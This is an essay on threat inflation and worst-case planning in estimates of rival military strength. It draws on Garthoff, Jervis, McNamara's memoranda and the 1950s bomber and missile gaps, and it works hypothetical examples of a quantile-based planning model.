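# Threat inflation and worst-case planning in estimates of rival military capability

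## What threat inflation is and how military estimates are made

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could soon have as many as 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads from Soviet soil to American cities. The historian Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, interprets the forecast as referring to the middle of 1961. The Soviet Union had four such missiles in place that year.

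States have often credited a rival with more military power than it turned out to have, and this habit, or part of it, is usually called threat inflation. The term implies blame, but an estimate can prove too high even when the people who produced it read poor evidence as well as anyone could. Threat inflation also differs from lying, because a liar knows that his figure is false, while a person who inflates a threat may believe every word of it or may say only true things. A general may plan for the most dangerous plausible enemy because he thinks falling short would be worse than overbuilding, without claiming that this enemy is the likely one. His worst-case plan becomes inflation only when people quote its numbers as a description of the rival.

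### Two ways of defining it

Benjamin Friedman, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, which need not involve lying. He imagines a skier on New Hampshire's beginner slopes whose friend warns her about avalanches with true stories of helicopter skiers killed by them in the Canadian Rockies. She comes away afraid of something very remote because the friend left out the probability. Friedman thinks American leaders often treat worst cases this way. He concedes that a prudent warning can be hard to tell from an inflated one, especially when it comes from someone whose job is to warn, such as an intelligence officer.

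The scholars Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify", a definition that appears in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*. Their standard is what an impartial analyst could have concluded from the evidence available at the time, whereas Friedman's is the actual danger. Dropping the word "attempt" extends their definition to officials who sincerely believe the exaggerated threat. Threat inflation then means presenting or believing a danger to be greater than the evidence available at the time supports.

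The two definitions can lead to different judgments of the same estimate. In December 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, the agencies wrote that one could not disregard the possibility that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war and was taking the first steps towards it. This is close to a textbook case of threat inflation by Friedman's definition, because the agencies raised a terrible possibility without giving a probability, and the war never came. The sentence probably passes under the evidence-based definition. Garthoff finds that the agencies had no concrete information about Soviet intentions in those years, and people who know nothing of an enemy's plans cannot rule much out. A strict reader might answer that putting such a sentence before the president implied a likelihood for which nobody had grounds. That objection is fair, but it concerns what the agencies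 knew, which matters only under the evidence-based definition.

Friedman would reply that this is too lenient on leaders. He suspects that scholars blame honest error too often, partly because that explanation flatters people whose job is to see clearly, and partly because politicians hide their dishonesty well. The record sometimes settles whether leaders made an honest error. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argued that information available before the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that many of the Bush administration's claims were specious, and that the administration withheld or manipulated information that would have weakened its case. If he is right, those claims count as inflation under either definition.

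### How the agencies produce an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with any dissents. The agencies start by collecting information. In the 1950s they learned about Soviet forces from radar stations that tracked missile tests from near the Soviet border, intercepted communications, German scientists who had returned from working in the Soviet Union, and later the U-2 spy plane. Satellite photographs became available only at the start of the 1960s. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each mainly responsible for intelligence in their own field, so the first figures for Soviet bombers came from officers of the American bomber force.

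The Office of National Estimates, a unit of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), drafted the estimates from 1950 to 1973. The office first circulated terms of reference, a list of the questions that the paper had to answer. The agencies sent in written contributions, and the office turned them into a draft. Representatives of every agency then met to argue over the text, a stage known as coordination. The finished paper belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, so a majority of agencies could not replace his view with theirs. An agency that still objected could put its disagreement in a footnote. Agencies were generally reluctant to do this, but the option meant that the office did not have to weaken every sentence until all of them could sign it.

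The paper behind the figure of 500, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), is a good example. Seven organisations helped prepare it. A committee of their intelligence chiefs approved the conclusions on 10 December and the longer discussion a week later, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction. The Army's intelligence chief dissented on the range of the first Soviet missile, which he thought would be shorter than his colleagues expected. The intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff, the body that serves the heads of the armed services, also dissented. He believed that two Soviet launches in August and September had been trials for satellites, and that the specific test programme on which the timetable depended had not yet begun. Neither man dissented from the figure of 500 itself.

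The procedure has changed less than the institutions around it. By 2011, when the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* described it, a National Intelligence Council under the Director of National Intelligence had taken over, but the steps were still terms of reference, drafting, a long coordination and approval by the heads of the agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request an estimate, and the National Intelligence Council can also begin one itself. The CIA's own account of the safeguards says that policymakers are excluded from analysis and coordination, and that any agency may dissent from any part of the text.

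Those safeguards do more to protect existing disagreement than to create it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the analysts whose earlier work it summarises, and that the drafting process adds little independent knowledge. Many agencies can therefore agree because they are relying on the same analysis.

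An NIE also describes only foreign forces. Comparing how both sides would fare in a war is a separate kind of work, called net assessment, and a reader who sees only the foreign half can badly misjudge how a war would go. In late 1990, intelligence assessments (though not an NIE) predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of these predictions, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former staff member complained that the Senate's intelligence committee had never received information about the American forces, including the plan to use stealth aircraft.

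### What the number in an estimate refers to

The most basic distinction in military estimates is between a rival's capabilities, what it is able to do, and its intentions, what it means to do, so two estimates can give the same number of missiles and still make different claims. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, treats the chance that a state will refrain from attacking as half of any threat assessment. Garthoff recounts that intelligence agencies in the early Cold War instead devoted nearly all their collection and analysis to capabilities, and that analysts often relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions. From 1946 to 1952 the agencies issued two parallel series of papers. One assessed whether Moscow might choose to start a war. The other described what Soviet forces could do if they attacked, usually at a date eighteen months to two years ahead, without estimating how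 likely an attack was. Each new paper moved the date forward, so anyone who read only the second series would always have seen a Soviet offensive about a year and a half away.

The figure of 500 missiles began as a statement about capability. Well into its discussion, the CIA paper explained that analysts had chosen the size of the programme arbitrarily, to see whether the Soviet economy could bear it, and that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build it. But the conclusions also circulated separately, without the discussion. They stated that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" missile capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote on the same page set a substantial operational capability at 500. A busy official could easily have read 500 as the number of missiles the Soviet Union intended to build.

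Projections of a rival's future forces can go wrong in more ways than estimates of its current forces, because they can be wrong both about what exists now and about what the rival will decide next. The NIEs on Soviet forces looked five years ahead, and a separate Pentagon series looked about ten. Photographs could not show missiles that had not been built, so analysts filled in the later years by asking what forces Soviet planners would think they required. Tables that looked like counts therefore included guesses about intentions. Garthoff shows that analysts based these guesses on American priorities. For example, they expected a large fleet of refuelling aircraft to extend the reach of Soviet bombers, because the US Air Force would have wanted one. Hindsight can show that a projection was wrong without showing that the rival lacked the ability to fulfil it. The Soviet Union had four missiles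 in 1961, which refutes the claim that it would deploy 500 but does not show that it could not have done so.

Estimates also differ in which future they describe. A most-likely estimate gives the outcome that analysts think most probable, and a worst-case estimate gives the most dangerous outcome they find plausible. Lin (2012) notes that many analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, although the worst case is rarely also the most likely. This is proper if the estimate is clearly labelled as a worst case, but in Garthoff's account it often was not. Nobody asked policymakers directly whether to plan against the most likely Soviet threat or the gravest, and intelligence officers sometimes decided for them by leaning towards the gravest.

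Vague language made the two harder to separate. In 1951 an NIE called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Two members of the board that supervised the drafting were uneasy about the phrase and asked their colleagues what odds they had in mind. One said about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another said 20 to 80, and the rest gave odds in between. A reader in the White House had little chance of knowing what the phrase meant when the people who had approved it disagreed so widely.

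### Telling inflation from honest error

These distinctions lead to a two-step test. The first step is to compare the estimate with what investigators later found. A projection should be compared with the forces that appeared, and an estimate of capability with what the rival could have done. If the estimate was too high, the second step is to ask whether the evidence available at the time supported it. The estimate was an honest overestimate if it did and inflated if it didn't, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Any claim about motive needs separate evidence.

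The size of the Soviet armed forces is a manageable test case. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he had 3,624,000 men under arms and would cut the number by a third. The current US National Intelligence Estimate put the total at 4,325,000, about a fifth higher. Some CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and the agency's director ordered a review. The US military services responded with figures that added up to even more than the existing estimate. Garthoff reports that when the CIA pressed the services to justify their figures in detail, in many cases they could not. The Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy had been counting ships, and neither had paid much attention to the number of men. By May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct.

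So the estimate fails at the second step as well as the first, and it was inflated under the evidence-based definition. Bad faith is harder to show. Through the early and middle 1950s, the American figure had stayed between 4 and 4.5 million while the actual number rose to nearly 6 million and fell again. Since the estimate was far too low in 1953 and too high in 1960, it seems more likely that the people making it had stopped checking than that they were trying to raise an alarm.

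The test has a problem with no simple solution, because estimating a threat can change it. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this mechanism in 1978 as the security dilemma, and Stigler sets out its steps. A state that fears attack buys weapons to protect itself. Few weapons are useful only for defence, so its neighbour sees the purchases as preparations for an attack and arms in turn. The first state takes this as proof of the hostility it feared and buys more. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. In Stigler's account, President Reagan's speeches and a military exercise called Able Archer led Soviet leaders in the early 1980s to fear an American attack, possibly a nuclear one without warning.

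American estimators almost never allowed for this. According to Garthoff, they treated Soviet forces as fixed, when those forces may have been partly a response to American ones. The thin evidence available from the Soviet side suggests that Soviet intelligence also exaggerated Western belligerence, and its estimates always assumed that the West would start the war. An estimate that is too high can therefore help to bring about the forces it predicts. If Washington builds up to counter a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles and Moscow builds more in response, a historian who later compares the forecast with the Soviet arsenal may find it more accurate than it would have been if Washington had not acted on it.

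## Why planners prefer to err on the high side

The intelligence officers who leaned towards the gravest plausible threat thought they were being careful. According to Garthoff, they reasoned that an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would "only bring over insurance". Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, reports that Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, described Jackson's view of Soviet intentions in much the same way. On this view, the United States should build up its arms whenever it was in doubt, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not.

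The argument for erring on the high side is that nobody knows a rival's strength exactly, so any force a country buys will probably turn out too small or too large. A country may lose a war if its force is too small, but a rich country can spare the extra money for one that is too large. A planner should therefore prepare for a stronger rival than the one he thinks most likely. This reasoning depends on asymmetric costs, meaning that underestimating a rival is thought to do far more harm than overestimating it.

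### How far above the best guess

A simple model gives the size of the margin. Suppose a planner must decide how many enemy missiles to prepare for. His country loses an amount a for each missile the rival has beyond the number planned for, and an amount b for each missile planned for that the rival doesn't have. Starting from a low number, raising the plan by one missile saves a if the rival has more than planned for and wastes b otherwise. He should keep raising it as long as the probability that the plan is too small, multiplied by a, is greater than the probability that it is large enough, multiplied by b. The two products are equal when the probability that the plan is large enough reaches a/(a + b).

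Statisticians call a point of this kind a quantile. The true value has a 90 per cent chance of being at or below the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) sets out the general result that a quantile is the best single number to give when the penalty grows in proportion to the error, but at different rates for overestimates and underestimates.

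In an invented example, a planner's best guess is that a rival has 50 missiles, and he thinks the true number is as likely to be above 50 as below it. His belief is lognormal, so he thinks the number is as likely to be more than double his guess as less than half of it. The "spread" (the standard deviation of the logarithm) measures how unsure he is. With a spread of 0.25, he thinks there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the number lies between 39 and 64, and with a spread of 1.0 that range widens to between 18 and 136. The table shows how many missiles he should prepare for.

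| Cost of a shortfall against an excess | Quantile | Plan with spread 0.25 | Plan with spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th percentile | 50 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th percentile | 59 | 98 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th percentile | 69 | 180 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th percentile | 89 | 512 |

These numbers are hypothetical. In the 9 to 1 row, a well-informed planner prepares for 69 missiles and a poorly informed one for 180, although both have the same best guess and neither is biased. The difference of 111 missiles is due entirely to the second planner's poorer information. A planner therefore needs a much larger margin for capabilities he cannot observe directly, such as a missile's accuracy or an AI model's skill, than for missile silos he can count in photographs.

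The planner who prepares for 180 missiles will prepare for too many nine times out of ten. A historian who found that a country had overbuilt in nine cases out of ten might suspect its officials of inflating the threat, but unbiased officials following this rule would overbuild just as often.

### Long lead times and lost wars

Planners prefer high estimates because losing a war is harder to reverse than ordering a weapon that turns out to be unnecessary. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, argued in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and having the ability to cope with it. American forces had to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society, because otherwise they might not deter the attack. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United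 States with a first strike, but he called the question in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way. One attraction of worst-case planning is that it leaves a country less exposed if it misjudges a rival's intentions.

The other argument for erring on the high side is that a response takes years to build. In late 1966, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara considered whether the Soviet Union might put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. He thought the Soviets could have the weapon ready by about 1971 or 1972 if they started at once, and that American intelligence would probably detect the tests about two years before that. Poseidon, a new submarine missile that McNamara was developing partly as a hedge against such a threat, needed about four years from the start of its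 1967 funding to its planned entry into service. If the United States had waited to detect the tests before starting Poseidon, the missile would have entered service about two years after the Soviet weapon.

The same memorandum contains some of the best evidence for planning high. In November 1965 an NIE predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 300 and 360 of its two newest types of intercontinental missile by the middle of 1968. A year later the agencies raised the figure to between 450 and 540. Soviet deployment had exceeded the estimate, but not the "higher than expected" case on which the Pentagon had based its own programme. If the Pentagon had planned only for the expected threat, it would have been underprepared within a year.

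The irreversibility of defeat is a weaker guide to how much a country should buy. A year earlier McNamara had told the president that the ability to destroy an attacker must exist "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". A planner who takes that literally treats a shortfall as infinitely worse than an excess, so a/(a + b) becomes 1 and no finite force is large enough in the example. McNamara avoided this by preparing for the worst *plausible* case, so the size of the force depended on what he and his staff thought plausible.

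The political scientist Richard Betts counts worst-case analysis among the most commonly proposed remedies for intelligence failures. He considers these remedies either impractical or "mixed blessings" that create new problems while solving old ones. Worst-case analysis creates one such problem when people apply it several times to the same estimate.

### Stacked worst cases

Suppose an analyst cannot count a rival's missiles and instead estimates the total by multiplying three quantities: the number of factories, the production lines per factory, and the missiles built per line. His best guesses multiply to 50. He is moderately unsure of each quantity, with a spread of 0.4, so to be safe he takes each one at its 90th percentile, which is 1.67 times his best guess. Together the three margins multiply the total by 4.65, and he reports 233 missiles.

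The analyst probably believes that he has reported the 90th percentile, but his figure is far above it. If the three quantities are independent, their errors partly cancel, because a rival with surprisingly many factories is unlikely also to have surprisingly many lines in each and surprisingly high output from every line. The combined spread is the square root of 3 × 0.4², or about 0.69, whereas adding the three spreads gives 1.2. The true 90th percentile is 2.43 times the best guess, or about 122 missiles. The chance that the rival has more than 233 is only about 1.3 per cent. Preparing for that many would make sense if a shortfall were about 75 times as bad as an excess, but the analyst meant to use a ratio of 9 to 1. These figures are again illustrations.

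The error shrinks if the quantities move together. A government that has ordered a crash programme, for example, will build more factories and run them harder. If all three quantities always rose and fell together, 233 would be the correct 90th percentile. An analyst who multiplies three high figures is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the rival will do well on all three at once.

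American nuclear planners had many opportunities to stack cautious assumptions. In his 1967 speech McNamara wanted them to be conservative "in all our estimates" of an aggressor's capabilities and intentions, which is close to an instruction to do so. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of his views, lists several quantities that entered the calculation, including the size of the enemy's forces, the effectiveness of his attack and the vulnerability of American weapons. The analysts used both the high and the low limits of their estimates. This is a sound precaution if someone then considers the whole range of results, but a planner who always took the unfavourable limit would have produced an overestimate, as the factory analyst did.

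By 1967 the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. McNamara estimated that 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, could destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The alert force was more than five times that size, which shows how large a force a series of cautious assumptions could justify. Many of the weapons might not have survived a surprise attack, however, so the ratio does not prove that anyone had combined several worst-case assumptions.

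### A plan is not an estimate

The planner who prepares for 180 missiles still believes that the rival is equally likely to have more or fewer than 50. He chose 180 as the number to be ready for, given his fears and how little he knows. If he tells his president that the rival *has* 180 missiles, he falsely presents a sensible planning figure as an estimate of the rival's arsenal. The error grows when another office takes 180 as the best guess and applies the same safety margin again. The plan then provides for about 650 missiles, and there is only about a 1 in 200 chance that the rival has more than that.

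People can make this mistake honestly. Gneiting cites work by three economists on forecasters who are asked for their "best" prediction without being told what "best" means. Some give the average of what they expect and some give the middle value. Others consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other, so they give a higher or lower quantile. The recipient cannot tell which of these he has been given.

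Gneiting also ran a simulation in which several forecasters predicted the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. One knew the process that generated the values. Another predicted 5 every day, although the long-run average was 1. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, which penalises high forecasts less, the forecaster who always predicted 5 scored better than the one who knew the process. Intelligence chiefs who punish underestimates and forgive overestimates could likewise reward analysts who estimate high over analysts who know more.

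Senator Gary Hart objected to confusing worst-case estimates with likely ones in a separate view attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The report covered a 1976 exercise in which outside experts challenged the official estimates. Hart thought worst-case analysis had real value but "should not be the mainstay" of a National Intelligence Estimate. The Director of Central Intelligence owed the president both a list of what an adversary might do and his own judgment of what was likely. Hart also regarded the exercise as a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, but his point about method holds even if he was wrong about that.

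McNamara had already shown how to do this. His draft memorandum of November 1965, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, discussed the expected threat and a graver one separately. The expected threat, taken from the NIEs, included 500 to 800 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1970. In the graver case, the Soviet Union would deploy both accurate missiles with several warheads each and a reasonably sophisticated missile defence. McNamara told President Johnson that he did not think this likely, but that it was within Soviet technical ability over the next ten years. He also gave the cost of part of the precaution against it, $210 million for Poseidon in the coming year. Johnson could tell which figures were estimates of Soviet forces and which were precautionary, while a reader of the 1957 forecast of 500 missiles could not.

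Intelligence analysts can make such a separation easier by reporting how unsure they are. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, a paper written for the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, argues that methods which try to eliminate uncertainty can make estimates less accurate and less clear, and that analysts should assess the uncertainty instead. Planners need that assessment to apply the quantile rule. If they receive only a best guess of 50 missiles, they cannot work out whether to prepare for 69 or 180. Nor can they recover the best guess if they receive only the figure of 180.

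### What an overestimate costs

In his version of the argument, Perle treats money as the only loss from overestimating a rival. Even that loss could be considerable, since in 1965 the armed services proposed to spend $50.5 billion on strategic forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion.

An exaggerated threat also draws attention away from other threats. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in 1978 that the greatest intelligence effort often went to the least likely Soviet action, a nuclear attack, at the expense of studying Soviet intentions and assertive Soviet behaviour elsewhere in the world. One could defend some of this imbalance, since a nuclear attack would have been far worse than the other possibilities. But a country that mainly studies the worst case may be unprepared for more likely ones.

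An overestimate can also persuade a country not to fight a war it would win easily. Mistaken forecasts of a long war over Kuwait led several American senators to oppose fighting. High estimates are therefore not always the safer choice. If those forecasts had led the United States to let Iraq keep Kuwait, the harm would have gone beyond wasted money.

The gravest cost is a war caused by fear. Jervis argues that states go to war more often because they are gloomy about the consequences of not fighting than because victory looks attractive. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed that events were moving against them, and the Germans thought that a quick victory would soon be beyond their reach. Historians call this a preventive war, one fought now to avoid a worse war later. The belief that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage added a motive for pre-emption,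 which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack. Jervis does not claim that Germany's fears were simply an overestimate of its rivals, and he suspects that the misjudgments of intentions in July 1914 were not crucial. He thinks it mattered more that the governments failed to foresee four punishing years of fighting, and that they might well have held back if they had known. Even so, the case shows how pessimism can be dangerous, because a state that exaggerates a rival's future strength gives itself the same reason to attack early.

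A planner can accept all of this and still use the quantile formula by including wasted attention, missed opportunities and unnecessary wars in b, the loss from each unit of excess. If including them lowers the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1, the poorly informed planner in the table should prepare for 98 missiles instead of 180. He would still be preparing for more missiles than his best guess.

### When the rival reacts

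More seriously, the formula treats the rival's strength as fixed but unknown to the planner, an assumption that Garthoff criticises in the American estimates. If the rival arms in response to the planner's choice, that choice changes the odds the planner used to make it.

Suppose the rival builds one extra missile for every two above 50 that the poorly informed planner prepares for. If he plans for 180, the rival builds 65 more, which moves the 90th percentile to 245. Planning for 245 moves it again. The process settles at 310, with the rival having built 130 extra missiles in response. The planner has a 90 per cent chance of having prepared for enough, as he thought he had at 180, but both countries have paid for a larger arsenal. If the rival matched every increase in full, the process would never settle. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the money wasted on unused weapons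 understates the cost of planning high.

McNamara's 1966 memorandum implied that each government would arm against what the other might build. He advised Johnson not to build a defence of American cities against a heavy Soviet missile attack. He reasoned that the Soviet Union, like the United States, needed to be able to destroy its attacker, so Moscow "would be forced to react" by enlarging its missile force. That would leave the United States no better off than before, he wrote. Yet he also held that the United States must plan on the assumption that Soviet cities would have some missile defence by the early 1970s, although he admitted that he could only guess at its eventual scale.

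Soviet testimony partly supports him. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the officials recalled that Moscow had sought more intercontinental missiles than Washington because it believed the Americans were trying to keep their lead. Soviet leaders did not feel secure even when they had more. Former officials may prefer to remember their build-up as defensive, so their accounts cannot settle the matter, but their explanation closely resembles what American planners said about themselves.

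The claim that extra weapons only waste money also assumes that a peaceful rival will recognise them as defensive. Jervis thinks that statesmen with peaceful intentions make this assumption too easily. During the Korean War, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that it must be hostile, since they thought it had no reason to be alarmed.

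Some rivals would arm or attack whatever their neighbours did. Jervis argues that Britain and France would have fought Hitler much earlier, when the balance favoured them, if they had understood him. He also warns that rising hostility does not prove that two states have frightened each other by mistake. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats before 1941 because their aims conflicted. Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States would fight to prevent it. The same extra missiles may therefore deter an aggressive rival but provoke a frightened one. A planner has to judge which kind he faces, even though worst-case planning seemed to make that judgment unnecessary. Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it.

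He advises choosing policies that will not fail disastrously even if they rest on wrong assumptions, and admits that neither statesmen nor scholars have fully worked out how. McNamara's treatment of missile defence in 1965 is a partial example. The Army wanted to deploy a full system called Nike-X for $12.7 billion over five years. McNamara refused, but asked for about $400 million to continue developing it for another year. This shortened the time the United States would need to build a defence if the threat grew, without giving Moscow a finished system to react to.

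## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

American officials in the 1950s did not have the satellites that could count Soviet missile launchers by the time McNamara was advising Johnson. Between 1955 and 1961, the intelligence agencies forecast far more Soviet heavy bombers, and then far more intercontinental missiles, than the Soviet Union turned out to have. Journalists and politicians compared these forecasts with American plans and spoke of a bomber gap and a missile gap, meaning dangerous Soviet leads, but neither lead existed.

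### From ten bombers to seven hundred

In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by the middle of 1959. Foreign observers first saw one at the 1954 May Day parade, a four-engined aircraft that the West called the Bison and compared with the American B-52. At a display over Moscow in 1955, Bisons flew past the reviewing stand in several formations, and observers thought there were at least 20. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates, they had probably seen the same ten aircraft more than once, and those were probably all the Bisons in existence. Because some aircraft in any air force are always under repair, analysts took 20 in the air to mean as many as 40 in all.

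In March 1956 the agencies credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber that had appeared in July 1955. They forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They based this forecast on what they thought Soviet factories could build and what they thought Soviet planners would require, so a miscounted fly-past could not by itself have produced the total of 700. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would feel bound to threaten American nuclear forces and, because Soviet missiles would not be ready in time to pose most of that threat, would put substantial effort into long-range bombers.

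The drafters wrote that they could not estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They also listed the possibility that Moscow would concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what it did. They still calculated that in 1959 the Soviets could launch about 815 bombers at the United States and get as many as 640 of them to their targets.

The U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, it passed over nine long-range bomber bases between 20 June and 10 July and found no Bisons at any of them. This suggested that the Soviets had few Bisons, but the bombers could have been elsewhere or still on the production line. CIA analysts learned more by studying the aircraft factories, using U-2 photographs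 and other technical intelligence. Garthoff credits this work with bringing the forecasts down.

The correction to the bomber estimate came later than the evidence warranted. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957) put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units. The previous summer's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The agency's estimators now doubted the standing forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but they advised against correcting it at once. They wanted several more months of evidence and did not want to change one figure separately from the rest of the annual estimate.

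In November 1957 the agencies lowered their forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 to between 400 and 600, and in December 1958 to between 100 and 200. John Eisenhower, the president's son, compared the two estimates for the White House staff in *Comparison of NIE 11–4–58 with NIE 11–4–57* and found them generally consistent except on long-range bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers.

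The 1956 forecast looks like an honest overestimate, since its drafters admitted that their grounds were weak. The forecast of 800 bombers remained official after May 1957, when the estimators already had evidence against it, and that is harder to call an honest mistake. Their deeper mistake was to assume that Soviet planners cared most about being able to reach America. Soviet factories were building medium bombers for use against Europe and Asia, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice the 700 medium bombers that the agencies had predicted.

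### Sputnik, the boasts and the pause in testing

Before the autumn of 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The first successful Soviet test in August and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October alarmed them, and they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. The forecast of up to 500 missiles followed in December. A year later the agencies still thought the Soviets could have 500 by 1962, or possibly 1961.

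In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that agency analysts who examined Soviet missile claims that June accepted this one as fact. Khrushchev benefited from foreign belief in missiles he did not have, because it gave him some of their diplomatic value before he had paid for them.

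American radar could follow tests of the Soviet missile, but in 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union went for a long period without one. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble. The pause fit either explanation, so the dispute depended on whether there was other evidence of deployment, such as crews in training or launch sites under construction, and nobody had found any.

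In August 1959 the CIA consulted the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and military officers who advised the agency. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more missile tests by the following July, but they had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet missile programme was moving at a deliberate pace and could put only about ten missiles into service in the short term. This conclusion ended the intelligence agencies' belief in a Soviet crash programme, although the panel still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

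The panel and the agencies both misjudged Soviet plans for the first Soviet missile, which Americans called the SS-6. The missile was huge and needed supercooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller one. Air Force officers had taken a pause in SS-6 tests as a sign of deployment. When the tests resumed, nearly everyone, including the agencies, inferred that the Soviets meant to deploy the missile widely. Parkinson and Potter call this a mistake made on the strongest evidence available.

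In February 1960 the agencies issued their first forecast of Soviet launchers, the pads and equipment used to fire missiles. The State Department later published the forecast's conclusions as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. As with the bombers, the drafters began with what the Soviets would need, and calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give them a very high assurance of severely damaging the bases of the American bomber force. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and the drafters saw no sign of one, so they forecast 140 to 200. The figures below are for launchers, and the actual numbers are from CIA analysis in the 1960s, as given by Parkinson and Potter.

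| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agreed forecast, February 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Senators attacked the forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 as too low, but it was at least 35 times too high. The Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, had explained that there was no missile gap because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. A week later, in January 1960, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, appeared before two Senate committees. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that his analysts were relying on more evidence as well as a new measure. The suspicion was understandable, since Gates's predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviets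 could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

### A search that found nothing

Dulles came out of the hearing angry and ordered a new review of every suspected launch site. The Air Force had not shared its own extensive list with the committee responsible for missile intelligence, and the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it from his own service. By April a working group had examined about 95 places, confirmed one, the already known test range, and rated four others as possible.

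Judging from American experience, CIA analysts also thought that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had photographed a particular site, but not why there was no sign of an effort on that scale. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. President Eisenhower's administration then ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and the analysts lost their best means of settling the question.

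In August the agencies abandoned a common forecast. Their estimate, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, set out three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The State Department, the Joint Staff and an intelligence adviser to the Secretary of Defense expected between 400 and 700. The Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find sites was important evidence, and that dismissing it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although the Army's own forecast of 200 was also more than twice the true figure.

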